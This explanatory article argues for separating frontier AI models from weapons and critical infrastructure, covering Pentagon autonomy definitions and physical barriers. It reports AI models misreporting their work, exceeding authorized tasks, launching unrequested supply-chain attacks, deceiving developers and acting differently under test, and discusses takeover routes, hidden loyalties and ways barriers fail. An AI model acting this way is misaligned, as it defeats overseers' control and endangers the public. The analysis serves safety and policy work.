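# Keeping the most advanced AI separate from weapons and critical infrastructure

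## What is to be kept apart, and the terms used

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for targets, steer weapons and plan operations. Utilities use it to forecast demand and look for faults. A proposal in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, would keep frontier models away from weapons that kill and from the controls of power, water and similar services. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

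The proposal has two parts, separation and human authorization. Separation means that nothing a frontier model produces can reach a gun or a valve as a command unless a person passes it on. Human authorization means that several people must approve any lethal act. An authorization layer is a point at which a named human must approve an action before it can proceed. Armed forces also use pre-authorization, in which a person approves a class of actions in advance, within set limits, rather than each act as it comes. A ship's captain who switches an anti-missile gun to automatic has pre-authorized its shots. Whether those shots count as human-approved depends on whether approval must cover each shot or can cover a class of shots.

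### One strike, step by step

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, lists three steps: identify, track and engage. American officers often use a longer list: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck that fires rockets from somewhere along a forest road.

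A surveillance drone films the road for hours, producing more footage than an analyst can watch carefully, so image-recognition software flags every frame that seems to contain a truck with launch rails. These flags are advice, and a wrong one wastes a few seconds of the analyst's time. Fixing the truck means establishing where it is and what it is. A program might compare the picture with intercepted radio signals and report an 80 percent probability that the vehicle is a launcher and not a logging truck. This is still advice, but it carries more weight because an officer who later sees the figure may never see the picture. When the truck drives off, software can track it by keeping the camera on it without human help, which is an action rather than advice but involves no force.

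Targeting, in the narrow sense, is the decision to strike this truck, now, with this weapon. A decision-support system is a program that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to decide on. It might put the truck at the top of a list of thirty. If an engineer connects that list to a launcher with an instruction to fire at whatever ranks first, the program makes the decision itself. The ranking code can stay the same, since the only difference is that its output goes to a launcher instead of a person.

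Engaging the truck means using the weapon against it. An operator may fire a missile that steers itself through the last seconds. Software may also choose when to fire, or fire the weapon itself. Afterwards, a program can compare images from before and after the strike. If it wrongly finds the launcher intact, the truck goes back to the top of the list.

People still do most of this work in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a single hit by a small piloted drone takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides to engage. Software can take over parts of those jobs. Some of it runs on the drone, where it recognizes objects or navigates without GPS. Other software coordinates many drones, merging feeds from many sensors and assigning tasks to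 hundreds or thousands of craft. CSIS calls this second kind orchestration and expects it eventually to carry autonomous decisions across the whole kill chain.

The Pentagon has projects at several of these steps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), their uses include identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

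### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised weapons

American policy, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it selects and attacks targets unless somebody intervenes.

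The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in. In the case of the rocket truck, the human's only task is to select the truck. "Fire and forget" homing missiles also count as semi-autonomous, even those that lock on only after launch, provided crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker has only what the operator selected in view when it switches on.

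Much therefore depends on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected. Under a broad reading of the definition, a human who selects a group once also permits the drones to search for targets.

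The categories depend on how a weapon is used as well as how it is built. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". But an operator still makes the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, which Just Security cites. The same aircraft can therefore serve as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, and a change in settings or orders would switch it between the two without visibly changing the machine.

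The wording of these definitions dates from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue an update, with a review every year. An updated directive would supersede the definitions given here.

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, in which a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The loop is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the directive:

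- A human is in the loop when the weapon is semi-autonomous and an operator selects the targets.
- A human is on the loop when the weapon selects and engages but operators can watch and halt it.
- A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and engages with no further intervention.

Other writers match them differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) applies "on the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and keeps "in the loop" for weapons like a pistol, which fires only when somebody pulls the trigger. It places the Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic anti-missile gun, out of the loop, because no sailor can monitor and react at anything like the gun's speed. Under the Congressional Research Service's scheme, a Phalanx with a sailor at the cut-off switch has a human on the loop. American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, uses the terms in yet another way.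 In the passages that appear in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a "human in the loop" system is one "in which a human initiates actions", and the doctrine also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. An official who promises a human in the loop may therefore mean that a person picked the target, or only that a person started the process. The directive's terms are safer to use because they name the step involved.

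### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as electricity, water, gas, transport and communications. The companies that run these systems use ordinary office computers for billing, email and customer records. They use other computers and controllers, called operational technology (OT), to run physical equipment such as turbines, valves and switches.

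One piece of such equipment is the circuit breaker in an electrical substation, the fenced yard where high-voltage lines meet. The breaker is a large switch that can cut the current on a line. A protective relay, a small dedicated computer, measures that current and opens the breaker within a fraction of a second if, for example, a tree falls across the wires. Nobody approves this because there isn't time. An operator in a distant control room can also open the breaker by clicking on a diagram, which sends a command over the utility's control network to a controller in the substation. The relay, the controller, the control network and the operator's workstation are all OT.

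An AI model that runs on an office computer and forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand has no direct path to the breakers if operators read the forecast and do the switching themselves. If the utility gives the same model an account on the control-room workstation, it can cut power to a district. The kill chain's division between advising, choosing and acting therefore applies here too. Unlike a command to fire a missile, which is plainly a use of force, a command to open a breaker is routine and looks the same whether the purpose is maintenance or sabotage.

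### A frontier model, a drone's image software and an old gun

The phrase "AI weapon" covers machines that have little in common. A frontier model is a general-purpose system, trained on enormous quantities of text, code and images, that can summarize intelligence reports, write software, draft a plan or operate a computer. Claude, made by Anthropic, is such a model, and its possible use in fully autonomous weapons was one subject of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Which models count as frontier models changes over time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years, though no less capable.

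The image-recognition software inside a drone, which engineers train on labeled pictures, only locates objects that resemble a tank or an aircraft, usually with a confidence score for each. It can't write a program or draft a plan, and it is small enough to run on the drone's onboard computer. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their paths after losing the radio signal and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritize targets.

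Software of this narrow kind may be enough for an autonomous weapon. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator. It is unclear how well it does this. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that the V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

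An automatic weapon may also contain no AI in today's sense. The Phalanx entered service around 1980. Its radar detects an approaching object, its computer checks the object's speed and course against rules that engineers wrote by hand, and the gun fires if they match. The sensor readings that trigger the gun are the weapon's target profile. None of this procedure was learned from data. Israel's Harpy drone has detected and attacked enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Autonomy in the directive's sense is therefore decades older than frontier models and requires very little intelligence.

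### The capability line and the function line

Two kinds of rule can govern these machines. A function line bars or limits a task, such as selecting targets, whatever machine performs it. A capability line bars a system from a use because of how capable its AI is. The two differ most clearly in how they treat a naval gun that fires automatically without AI and a frontier model that only drafts target lists. The table uses a strict version of each, in which the function line forbids any machine to select and engage targets by itself and the capability line forbids any frontier model to take any part in targeting.

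| System | Strict function line | Strict capability line |
|---|---|---|
| Naval gun on automatic, no AI | Forbids it | Permits it |
| Drone with narrow image software that selects its own targets | Forbids it | Permits it |
| The same drone, homing on a target that an operator selected | Permits it | Permits it |
| Frontier model that drafts a target list for an officer | Permits it | Forbids it |
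| Frontier model that selects targets and sends the command to fire | Forbids it | Forbids it |

The separation proposal draws a milder capability line than the one in the table. It denies frontier models a direct path to weapons, but still allows them to produce a list that an officer reads, checks and acts on. If the officer approves every entry without looking, the review adds very little, and the model comes close to making the choice. Whether the milder line holds in practice therefore depends on how people use the list, which can't be determined from a wiring diagram.

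Directive 3000.09 draws a line based on function. The Congressional Research Service says its definitions are grounded mainly in the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, "rather than in the technological sophistication of the weapon system". The Department of Defense asks for additional testing when a weapon contains AI, but it sets no capability threshold above which a model may not be used in one. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to a frontier model that drafts target lists on a headquarters computer.

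CSIS wants to close part of that gap by counting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. The function line would then cover software at headquarters as well as drones. It would still permit a model that drafts target lists for an officer, however capable the model is.

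## The case for separation, premise by premise

The main argument for separation has four premises:

1. The most capable AI models sometimes act outside what people have authorized them to do.
2. No test available today can rule this out before a model goes into use.
3. A link to weapons or infrastructure can turn such an act into harm that nobody can undo.
4. Separation prevents more harm than it causes.

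The argument requires only that a model pursue an ordinary task too persistently, not that it be hostile. Evidence that models overstep their instructions grew quickly during 2026. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the disadvantages of separation, especially the military disadvantage of holding back while a rival does not.

### Frontier models sometimes exceed their authority

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it said that it had shelved the release because the model fell short of the company's safety standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1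 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also used external tools when that was unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a hard task is finished. But an agent that works around obstacles may also work around limits people set on purpose, since either a bug or a security rule can block a login. Jain said the right balance remains difficult to find, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If so, the problem may return whenever developers train models to work longer without help.

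The size of the problem is harder to establish. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, but the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not say which two. Figures are available for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran it through simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often it carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, slipping malicious code into software that other people would install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

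The details matter more for this argument than the percentages. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it kept attacking after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. Its reasoning sometimes identified an action as out of scope, then justified it anyway as harmless or not expressly forbidden. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. The 29.2 percent is a poor estimate of how often the released product would do this, but it is good evidence that a clear written instruction does not reliably stop the model. In July 2026, outside any simulation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

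Developers also publish risk ratings, usually in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. These ratings mostly measure what a model could do, rather than whether it stays within its orders. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company rates both "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry, and that Astra is its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra the critical cybersecurity rating. Mint explains that a model with that rating, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Such a model could do a great deal if it overstepped its orders,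 though the ratings don't show that it will.

Critics of a special rule for frontier models can reply that much simpler software also kills by mistake. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and a weapon that picks a target from faulty sensor data before the operator can override it. Weapons with this kind of software are already used in war. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets, reportedly uses AI to find them. A ban on connecting frontier models to weapons would not protect anyone from the Lancet. It might lead to more deaths, because a frontier model may be better than a drone's small image program at telling an ambulance from an army truck.

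This is a good reason to regulate narrow software too, but the two kinds of system fail differently. Image software that mistakes a tractor for a tank attacks the tractor. It can't go on to invent a false identity or break into a second system, both of which frontier models have done in tests or in the real world. Separation would still let a frontier model warn the operator about the ambulance, but it would forbid a direct link, even one that could only cancel a shot. Such a link might spare civilians, but the model could also use it to switch off a defence during an attack.

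### Tests cannot rule it out in advance

The GPT-6.1 Astra episode is also evidence for testing. OpenAI looked for unsafe behavior, found it and held the model back. Someone who trusts this process could argue that a military should require the same tests, set a high standard and connect only models that pass.

Testers can learn little about rare behavior from a passed test. Suppose a model oversteps on a fraction *p* of tasks, independently each time. The chance that testers see no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean runs, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 30 oversteps a day for an agent that takes on 10,000 tasks a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million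 clean runs.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon whose designers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Tuning it to pass those tests can worsen its performance elsewhere, and engineers may not notice because they can't fully trace how the model reaches its decisions. Frontier models may also recognize when they are in a simulation, as AISI noted. If a model behaves better when it does, clean test runs are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

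Armies can fairly answer that they never have proof of safety. Missiles go astray, soldiers shoot the wrong people, and commanders accept a known rate of both. One reason to ask more of AI is that its failures can be linked, while ordinary failures are mostly separate events. If a thousand shells each have a one percent chance of failing, about ten will fail, scattered across the battlefield. A thousand drones that run copies of one model share its faults, so a single unforeseen situation could make all of them fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. An average failure rate doesn't show this risk. Relying on that rate also means assuming that conditions stay the same, but a model that looks for ways around an obstacle may fail exactly where its designers left a gap.

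OpenAI has not relied on testing alone. It paused training of its most capable systems in September 2026 after a further incident, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. That doesn't prove that this restriction will work, or that testing can't improve. But a military that connected the same models to weapons would be trusting their behavior more than the company that knew them best did.

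### A physical link can make the harm irreversible

If one of AISI's simulated attacks had been real, engineers could have removed the malicious code, warned the people who installed it and issued new passwords, though the repair might have been slow and expensive. The damage from a missile launch can't be repaired in a comparable way, and a false alarm can escalate beyond the first shot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI weapon on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back or recommends that soldiers do so. The other side then has real casualties to respond to, whatever caused them.

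RAND, an American policy research organization, examined the extreme version of this danger in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try.

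The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. The world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not target everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would raise less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of pathogens might come close to total lethality, and RAND could not rule out extinction if something then hunted down the isolated communities. Climate was the worst case. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it unclear what part AI would play.

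Across these scenarios, the team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key "cyber-physical systems", the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Cyber-physical systems are machines that software controls, such as missile launchers and chemical plants. RAND concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. If that is right, the probability that an AI causes extinction can't be higher than the probability that it gains control of such machines, which separation is aimed directly at preventing.

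Separation doesn't block every route by which AI could lead to nuclear use, however. The report describes three. A government could deliberately put AI into its launch decisions, which separation would forbid. An AI could break into nuclear systems through their network connections, which good separation would make harder. Or an AI could feed false warnings and faked data to the people who decide, and a person would then give the order. Separation does nothing about the third route, because the AI never needs a connection to the missile.

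The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, thinks RAND set the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in their way. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of nine million, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control by such means could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. The group also objects that RAND had no reason to assume a very advanced AI would use only three methods.

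The comparison with Rotterdam is loose, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country. But the general point strengthens the case for separation. The argument for keeping models away from launchers doesn't depend on extinction being possible, or even on an AI that seeks power. The rule would be worth having if it prevented one mistaken strike that would have started a war. RAND's study offers narrower support. Its researchers began skeptical that AI could cause extinction and ended by opposing a halt to AI development, but they still found that AI would need control of physical systems to cause it.

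An obvious objection to separation is that a sufficiently capable AI could build or seize the weapons it needed without anyone connecting it to them. Most people who make this objection have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reasons to doubt that barriers would contain a superintelligence. Human attackers used the Stuxnet computer worm to cross an air gap, the absence of any network connection between two systems. In role-playing experiments over a decade ago, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and often talked a human gatekeeper into releasing him. A real superintelligence might hire people with stolen money, invent weapons nobody has thought of, or take over machines that were never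 meant as weapons.

RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots under an attacker's control. In its example, hijacked robots, drones and driverless trucks carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other driverless vehicles block the highways to keep fire engines out. A rule that covered only military launchers and power stations would not apply to any of the machines in that attack. RAND has also used a crisis exercise in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

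Vermeer and his colleague Chad Heitzenrater still think barriers can be useful. Their paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, starts from the premise that even a superintelligence must obey physics and the limits of computation. Its attempts to persuade people may also fail. If a safeguard requires several people to act together, the AI must win over all of them, and each attempt gives someone a chance to raise the alarm. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect safeguards to prevent some actions, delay others and expose the attacker, but they don't promise perfect containment, and they acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis. The forum commentary describes them as much too hopeful about existing safeguards, yet it recommends giving fewer people access to weapons and vital infrastructure and increasing the number of people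 an AI would have to convince.

*Option control*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, helps show where the disagreement lies. If an AI has no course of action with any real chance of leading to a takeover, its motives no longer matter for that danger. Many people who work on AI safety assume that nobody can arrange this for a superintelligence, and some hold that only another superintelligent agent could stop one. They may be right, but the models that armies and utilities could connect today are not superintelligent, and a human approval step can stop many of the things they might do. Even for a stronger system, a ready-made link would remove the work of breaking in and the risk of being noticed. Late remedies also look poor. In a paper on countering a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable.

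So the objection succeeds against the claim that separation is a complete defence against superintelligence, but it is a much weaker reason to connect existing models to weapons or critical infrastructure.

### What separation costs

Whether separation is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the yearly chance that a directly connected model commits a serious unauthorized act, *H* the harm it would do, *f* the share of that harm that separation would prevent, and *C* the yearly cost of separation. Separation is worth having if

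*q* × *f* × *H* > *C*.

If the chance of an act that kills 100,000 people is one percent a year, and separation prevents half of the harm, the left side comes to 500 lives a year. These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured *q* for a weapon, and the estimate of *f* depends on how well the barriers work. *C* includes any increase in the chance of losing a war, so it can be enormous too, and an enormous *H* isn't enough to justify separation.

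According to the arms-race objection, rival governments might connect their most advanced models to weapons even if both would prefer that neither did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that AI-enabled weapons, and the careful integration of AI into command and control, are "increasingly essential for military strength". They doubt that voluntary pauses can change the competition between states. For example, two equal armies might each have thousands of drones. If one has an officer pass on every order that a frontier model proposes, and the other lets the model send orders straight to the drones, the second army acts first. The more careful army can foresee this. It also can't easily check a rival's promise to keep an officer involved, because the same program works with or without one.

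The logic is sound if the military advantage of connecting a model is greater than the danger to the state that connects it. But a state that connects an unreliable model may strike its own troops, start a war it didn't want or lose control of the system. If that expected loss exceeds the advantage, the state does better to keep its models separate whatever its rival does. Hendrycks and colleagues make part of this argument themselves, warning that a state which loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every state. They also list meaningful human control over AI-assisted command as a problem that armed forces must still solve.

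Governments may overrate the advantage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that nobody knows how much AI weapons will change a battle, so policymakers may assume a large effect for fear of investing too little. Their rivals see the investment and respond in kind. Two RAND papers also cast doubt on whether speed is the right goal. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster as AI advances, which they distinguish from a plan to win the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive strategy.

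Separation is a small disadvantage where a decision can wait a few minutes, as it can for most target lists and war plans. The disadvantage is greater in a fight between large drone swarms, where the human step that separation requires may take longer than the engagement. In such a fight, the case for one side separating alone is weak unless its models are so unreliable that connecting them to its weapons would hurt it more than the enemy.

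Defenders also object that separation could make their response too slow. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to a sea-skimming missile, and malicious code can spread through a utility's network before managers can meet. Attackers will use frontier models to move even faster. A defender who has to find an authorized person at night may lose the ship or the substation.

For the shortest deadlines, this objection doesn't count against separation. The Phalanx gun and the protective relay already act without approval, and neither contains a frontier model, so separation wouldn't affect them. Cyber defence is harder, because recognizing a new kind of attack may require the general ability that frontier models have. One answer is to have the model look for flaws in advance, draft repairs and write simple rules such as "disconnect this network if these signals appear", which engineers check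 and install on ordinary equipment. The fast response then comes from software that people have read, provided the engineers do check each rule.

Separation also has civilian costs. Vermeer and colleagues would push robot makers toward specialized machines and ban some combinations of abilities, but they admit that few if any restrictions would avoid economic harm. In his magazine article, Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about the benefits they expect from it. Separation gives up much less than a shutdown. A water company would lose the savings from letting a frontier model control its valves, but it could keep using the model for other work.

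### Soldiers can refuse orders

Another argument for keeping AI away from weapons is that people who want to seize a government by force need others to carry guns, drive tanks and guard buildings, and those others can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to take power in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If machines replace soldiers and officials, a small group no longer needs broad cooperation. A head of state could order military AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty that surfaces only on the day of the coup. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade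 and break into computers while everyone else has weaker ones. They propose sharing access to AI systems among many people, searching the systems for hidden loyalties, and setting rules that forbid them to help with coups.

GPT-6.1 Astra did more than anyone had authorized. The worry here is nearly the reverse, that a weapon will do exactly what its commander wants. Making weapons more obedient can't solve both problems, and letting them decide when to disobey brings the first one back. Requiring several independent people to approve lethal force helps with both. It also restores some of the check that soldiers provide, because any one of the approvers can refuse.

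Skeptics can reply that soldiers have carried out many coups and that armies train for obedience. An AI might even refuse an unlawful order more consistently than a frightened conscript would, but that depends on who writes its instructions and who can change them. A plotter has to persuade or replace human soldiers one group at a time, and any of them may talk. If he controls the software, one secret change could turn every machine to his side at once. Requiring several people to approve a strike also adds little protection over requiring one if they all owe their jobs to the person planning the coup.

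### Human dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if the weapons never made a mistake. They hold that a machine that selects a person to kill treats that person as a pattern of data, because nothing in the process understands what a life is or could decide to show mercy. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this concern with the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, arguing that a human should always decide whether to use lethal force because machines have no morality and do not face death themselves.

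Victims may be no better off when a human decides. An artilleryman who shells a map coordinate doesn't know whom he is killing and has no chance to show mercy. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, requiring the artilleryman instead would sacrifice lives so that a human could make the decision. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that the artilleryman can still be ashamed, stand trial or refuse to fire, and that a society loses something when it gives this up, even if casualties fall. Test results can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether weapons should be judged only by how many people they harm or whether people also have a right to a human decision about their death.

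Advance approval is a difficult case for anyone who accepts the argument. An officer who permits a drone to attack any armed man in a valley for the next six hours has made a human decision, but has not decided to attack any particular man.

### Which line each argument supports

An argument supports a capability line if replacing the frontier model with the simplest machine that could do the same job would make the argument much weaker. If the argument would be just as strong, it supports a function line, because the problem is the task itself.

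| Argument | With simple software in place of the frontier model | Line it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Models find ways around their limits | Loses most of its force | Capability |
| Tests miss rare behavior | Weaker, though image software also fails in new terrain | Mainly capability |
| Mistakes with weapons are irreversible | As strong as before | Function |
| Machines may not refuse a coup leader's orders | Mostly as strong, since obedient simple drones would do | Mainly function |
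| A machine's decision to kill violates dignity | As strong as before | Function only |

A frontier model adds to the danger of a coup because it can do the work of planners and staff officers who might otherwise refuse. But a plotter with ten thousand simple drones and a few loyal technicians may not need such a model. The dignity argument does not support a capability line. It also covers less than most function lines, because it applies only when the target is a person. It is no objection to a gun that shoots down missiles or to software that runs a water plant.

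A missile strike can't be undone, whatever system launches it, so irreversibility alone can't justify singling out frontier models. It supports the capability line only alongside the evidence that frontier models get around limits and that tests can't rule out such behavior. That evidence is recent, and much of it comes from computer security tests rather than weapons. If developers learned to build models that reliably stayed within their authority, the capability line would lose most of its support, but the arguments about dignity and coups would not be affected.

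Simmons-Edler and colleagues would draw the boundary by technique instead. They want extra oversight of any military system that depends on machine learning in a way that brings risks such as misidentified targets or unpredictable escalation, and that helps to decide or advise on the use of lethal force with some degree of autonomy. Their rule would cover a drone's narrow image software as well as a frontier model that drafts target lists, but not the Harpy, whose simple radar-tracking they regard as predictable. They also criticize definitions that apply only to "full autonomy" or superhuman learning, because these exclude most weapons now in use. A capability threshold has the same weakness if it is set too high. If it moves with the frontier, a model that was too dangerous to connect to a launcher becomes permissible once other models overtake it.

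## Physical and technical separation: what each barrier blocks

A water company can keep a frontier model away from its pumps by leaving the two unconnected, by installing a device that passes data in only one direction, or by fitting a mechanical stop that no program can move. An army can keep the model in a data center and put only simple software in the weapon. Each barrier blocks something different, but each leaves at least one route by which the model's output can affect a machine, usually because people or software updates routinely cross the barrier.

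### Air gaps

An air gap rules out automatic data transfers as well as network connections, according to Synac's glossary entry *air gap*. A person must move any data by hand, as in the entry's example of someone carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another.

An air gap blocks anything that needs a live connection. A model on computer A can't send a command to a launcher on computer B, watch the result and try again. But a person can still carry files across on a disk without knowing what is on it. Technicians also bring in software updates, maintenance laptops and new equipment, any of which can carry code that nobody at the site has read. A technician can copy a model's output across without reading it and still meet the definition of an air gap, but this defeats the purpose of separation.

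Air gaps also tend to disappear. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes that the networks running industrial plants used to be isolated from the internet and now increasingly connect to business systems. Some owners may not know they have lost the gap. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in six other countries, gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a plant, which an outsider could use even though it may not appear on any network diagram.

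### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data leave a network but lets none in. *Data Diode*, a definition from the American standards agency NIST, covers any device that "allows data to travel only in one direction". In a common design, an optical fiber has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so the sensor end cannot send a signal back. The NCSC says this design prevents staff from reopening the return path by mistake when they change a setting.

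A water company could use such a device to send pump readings to a frontier model on its office network. If the model reports that a bearing is wearing out, an operator who agrees can stop the pump from the control room. The model can't stop the pump itself because it can't send messages back through the device. NCSC recommends a similar arrangement for plant records that office staff need, in which the plant copies the records out to a buffer network and office systems query the copy.

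A data diode doesn't examine what passes through it. If engineers install one to bring files into a secret network, it keeps secrets from leaking out but lets in malicious code along with everything else. Some designs use two diodes, one in each direction, with software to manage the traffic. NCSC advises against this, and the pair amounts to a two-way connection.

Where data has to travel both ways, an organization can put a guard between the networks. NIST defines a guard as a computer that acts as a gateway between systems with different security policies and is trusted to control transfers between them. A guard can check that a message has the right form and that its numbers fall within an allowed range, so it could reject an order to run a pump at five times its rated speed. But it would probably pass an order to stop the same pump during a fire, because the command is valid and only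 the timing is wrong.

### Hardware interlocks

A hardware interlock is a physical part that makes an action impossible until some condition holds. For example, switches in a microwave oven cut the power when the door opens. A weapon's firing circuit might contain a switch that closes only when a crew member turns a key. No software can fire the weapon while the key is out if the firing current has to pass through that switch. But if the switch only sends a signal to a computer that controls firing, an error in that computer can defeat the interlock.

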